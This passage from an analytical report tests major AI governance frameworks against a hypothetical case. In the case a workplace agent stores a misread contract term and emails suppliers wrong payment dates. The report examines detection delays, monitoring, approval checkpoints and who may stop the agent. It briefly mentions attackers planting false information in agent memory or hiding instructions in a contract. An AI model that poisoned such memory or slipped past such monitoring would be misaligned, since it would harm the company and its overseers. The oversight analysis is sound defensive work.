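The agencies recommend investigating security incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), in which investigators examine how people, software and controls worked together, not only the component that failed. Here, an investigator would ask why one contract could affect messages to every supplier and why nobody was reading the replies. The wrong payment date is not a security incident in the usual sense, but the method would still be useful.

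None of these provisions specifically calls for the time a failure began. The gap is minor because a company with complete, dated logs could work out that time.

### When someone could have known

Anyone who compared the first wrong message with the supplier's contract could have found the mistake on Tuesday afternoon. None of the five frameworks sets a maximum detection delay or calls for the company to choose one.

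A company that checks messages every 12 hours meets clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 and finds the mistake after 16 messages. A company that reviews them once a month can also meet the clause, but if nobody noticed the complaint, the agent would send 304 wrong messages before the task ended on Friday.

NIST comes closest to measuring the delay. Under Measure 2.6, safety metrics should reflect real-time monitoring and "response times for AI system failures", but the Core doesn't define when the response time begins. If the company counted from Ines's discovery and stopped the agent ten minutes later, it would report a ten-minute response time and leave out the preceding 42 hours.

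#### Alarms that would have missed it

Several of the recommended checks would probably have missed the mistake. IMDA suggests alerts for attempts at unauthorised access and for repeated tool calls, but the agent had permission to send email and sent its usual four messages an hour. The agencies recommend checking whether an agent has drifted from its approved objective, but this agent was still querying invoices as Mara had asked.

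The agencies' advice to confirm critical parts of an output against several sources fits the case much better. A program could have checked each payment date against the contract and the accounting system before the message was sent, and would have blocked the first wrong date.

#### Approval before sending

Human approval could also have prevented all 168 messages. IMDA lists "sending communications" among the irreversible actions that may need approval. The agencies say a checkpoint may be appropriate for actions such as "network egress", meaning data leaving the company's network. An email to a supplier fits both descriptions.

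But the agent planned to send 384 messages over the four days. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 13 hours, and the reviewer would have to check the payment term every time. It would be easier to approve the term once, before the agent used it. Neither IMDA nor the agencies list saving a note as an example of an action that needs approval, so a company following their examples might not think to do this.

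#### Letting suppliers report the mistake

The suppliers were well placed to notice a wrong payment date, and three of the frameworks would have helped them report it:

- IMDA recommends giving people who interact with an agent a human contact in case it malfunctions (2.4.2).
- NIST recommends ways for users and affected communities to report problems (Measure 3.3).
- ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control that lets interested parties report adverse impacts (A.8.3).

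If each message had included the address of a person who read the replies, the company might have learned of the mistake on Tuesday afternoon. Including an address would have taken much less work than reviewing every message. But it depends on a supplier noticing the mistake and writing back, so it can only supplement the company's own checks.

The AI Act's transparency rule, which already applies to ordinary agents, could help a little, because a supplier who knows an AI system wrote the message may be more likely to question an unexpected payment date. But the rule does not give the supplier a person to contact.

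### Who could stop the agent

Suppose that on Thursday morning Mara is on a flight and Ines doesn't know whether she may stop a colleague's task. While she finds out, another wrong message goes out every 15 minutes.

NIST addresses this problem most directly. Under Manage 2.4, the company should have mechanisms to deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The responsibilities for doing so should be "assigned and understood". If the company had followed this advice, Ines would know whether to stop the agent herself and, if not, whom to call.

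IMDA and the agencies recommend ways to stop an agent but don't ask the company to decide which channel members may use them. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests telling users "how and when to override the system" (B.8.2), which would also have helped Ines, but this is only guidance on how to apply a control.

Stopping the agent does not correct its memory. If Mara lands and restarts the task before anyone changes the note, the agent will keep using the wrong term. The rollback that the agencies recommend would solve the problem only if it also restored the agent's memory from before 2 p.m. on Tuesday, and the guidance does not mention restoring memory.

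### Who answers for the result

All five frameworks assign some responsibility, mostly at the level of organisations, teams and roles. For example, NIST wants senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3). Under control A.10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company must divide responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and other outside parties.

These provisions would give the company a responsible manager and a clear relationship with the agent's vendor, but they would not settle whether Mara or Felix should have checked the effects of Felix's addition. The company would have to write its own rule to fill this gap, though a simple one could do it, such as one owner for each thread.

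### Duration, memory, shared instructions and privacy

Four features make Mara's task harder to govern than a short request from one person. The frameworks mention some of them, but usually when discussing a different problem.

| Framework | Task duration | Agent memory | Several people instructing one agent | Private communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore framework | Warns against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for extended periods; recommends authority limited to a session or period (2.1.2) | Yes, mainly as a privacy and security risk | Yes, as an unsolved identity problem (2.1.2) | Lists internal communications as data that could leak (1.2.2) |
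| Joint agency guidance | Recommends being able to interrupt long-running tasks ("Performance monitoring") | Recommends monitoring it | No | Covers communication between agents, not private channels |
| NIST documents | No | No | No rule; the draft paper asks about acting on a person's behalf | Only privacy risk in general (Measure 2.10) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only processing duration, as a possible performance measure (B.6.2.6) | Not in the requirements or controls | Not in the requirements or controls | Only privacy in general (B.5.4) |
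| EU AI Act | Requires start and end times in logs only for remote biometric identification (Art. 12) | No specific rule; Art. 15 covers systems that continue to learn | No | Leaves the confidentiality of communications to other EU law (Art. 2) |

The agencies recommend limits that can "interrupt long-running tasks", mainly to control resource use and disrupt attacks. An agent that sends four emails an hour uses few resources, so a limit on resource use might never interrupt it. IMDA's advice to limit an agent's authority to a session or period would be more useful. If Mara had to renew the task every 24 hours, she would do so at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, after 16 wrong messages. She would notice the mistake then only if she read some of the messages before renewing.

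IMDA warns that an agent with persistent memory may leak sensitive information, and that attackers may plant false information in that memory. Neither happened in this task, where the agent misunderstood a genuine contract and saved its misunderstanding. IMDA also describes a similar chain of errors, in which an invented inventory figure leads an agent to order too much or too little stock (1.2.3). A company that read the two passages together could see that a wrong note in an agent's memory is dangerous.

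ISO/IEC 42001 recommends monitoring AI systems that keep learning, which it describes as further training the model on new data (B.6.2.6). Saving a note changes what the agent reads but not the model. The company should still monitor the agent's performance under the same guidance, but nothing in it would direct the company to check the saved notes. It is unclear whether the AI Act's rule for systems that continue to learn would cover these notes.

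Only the channel's 12 members can notice the mistake there, and none of the frameworks discusses how this weakens supervision. Any passages on privacy are about protecting private information, which is necessary but doesn't help the company find out that the agent has gone wrong.

### Do general principles already cover the case?

A defender of these frameworks could argue that they don't need to mention purchasing agents or private channels. "Monitor the system" applies to every channel, and rules written for this year's products would soon be out of date. ISO/IEC 42001 supports this argument. It appeared in 2023, before the current workplace agents, yet its clause 10.2 would still require the company to look for the other wrong messages.

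A fixed deadline could also do harm. A check every 12 hours would be too infrequent for an agent that makes payments and needlessly frequent for one that drafts a monthly report. The choice of case also affects the results. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in the warehouse contract, the joint agency guidance would have offered much more specific advice.

One way to test the argument is to ask whether a company could follow a principle in good faith and still have the problem. The general principle on stopping the agent works well. If the company has decided who may deactivate the agent and made sure that people know, Ines can act quickly however long the task. The general duty to investigate causes also works, because it covers a wrong note as much as any other fault.

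The provisions on data sources cover the case only if the company treats the agent's notes as data. That interpretation is reasonable, but careful companies could disagree about it. An auditor who wants to be sure should ask to see the source of a particular note.

The general principle is not enough for detection, because a company can follow a documented monitoring schedule exactly and still discover the mistake after the task has ended. Whether the agent sends 16 or 168 wrong messages depends on how long detection takes, and the frameworks set no limit on that delay. They could require each company to set its own maximum for each task.

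General principles also don't resolve the conflict between Mara's and Felix's instructions. The company can record both and still have no rule about whether Felix may widen the task. That may not matter for ordinary additions, but this one added a new group of suppliers with different contracts.

In a private channel, the advice to monitor an agent can also conflict with data protection law. A check that compares outgoing payment dates with contracts avoids most of this conflict, because it doesn't use the conversation. But to find out whether the agent misunderstood Felix, someone would have to read what he wrote, and the frameworks include no procedure for deciding who may.
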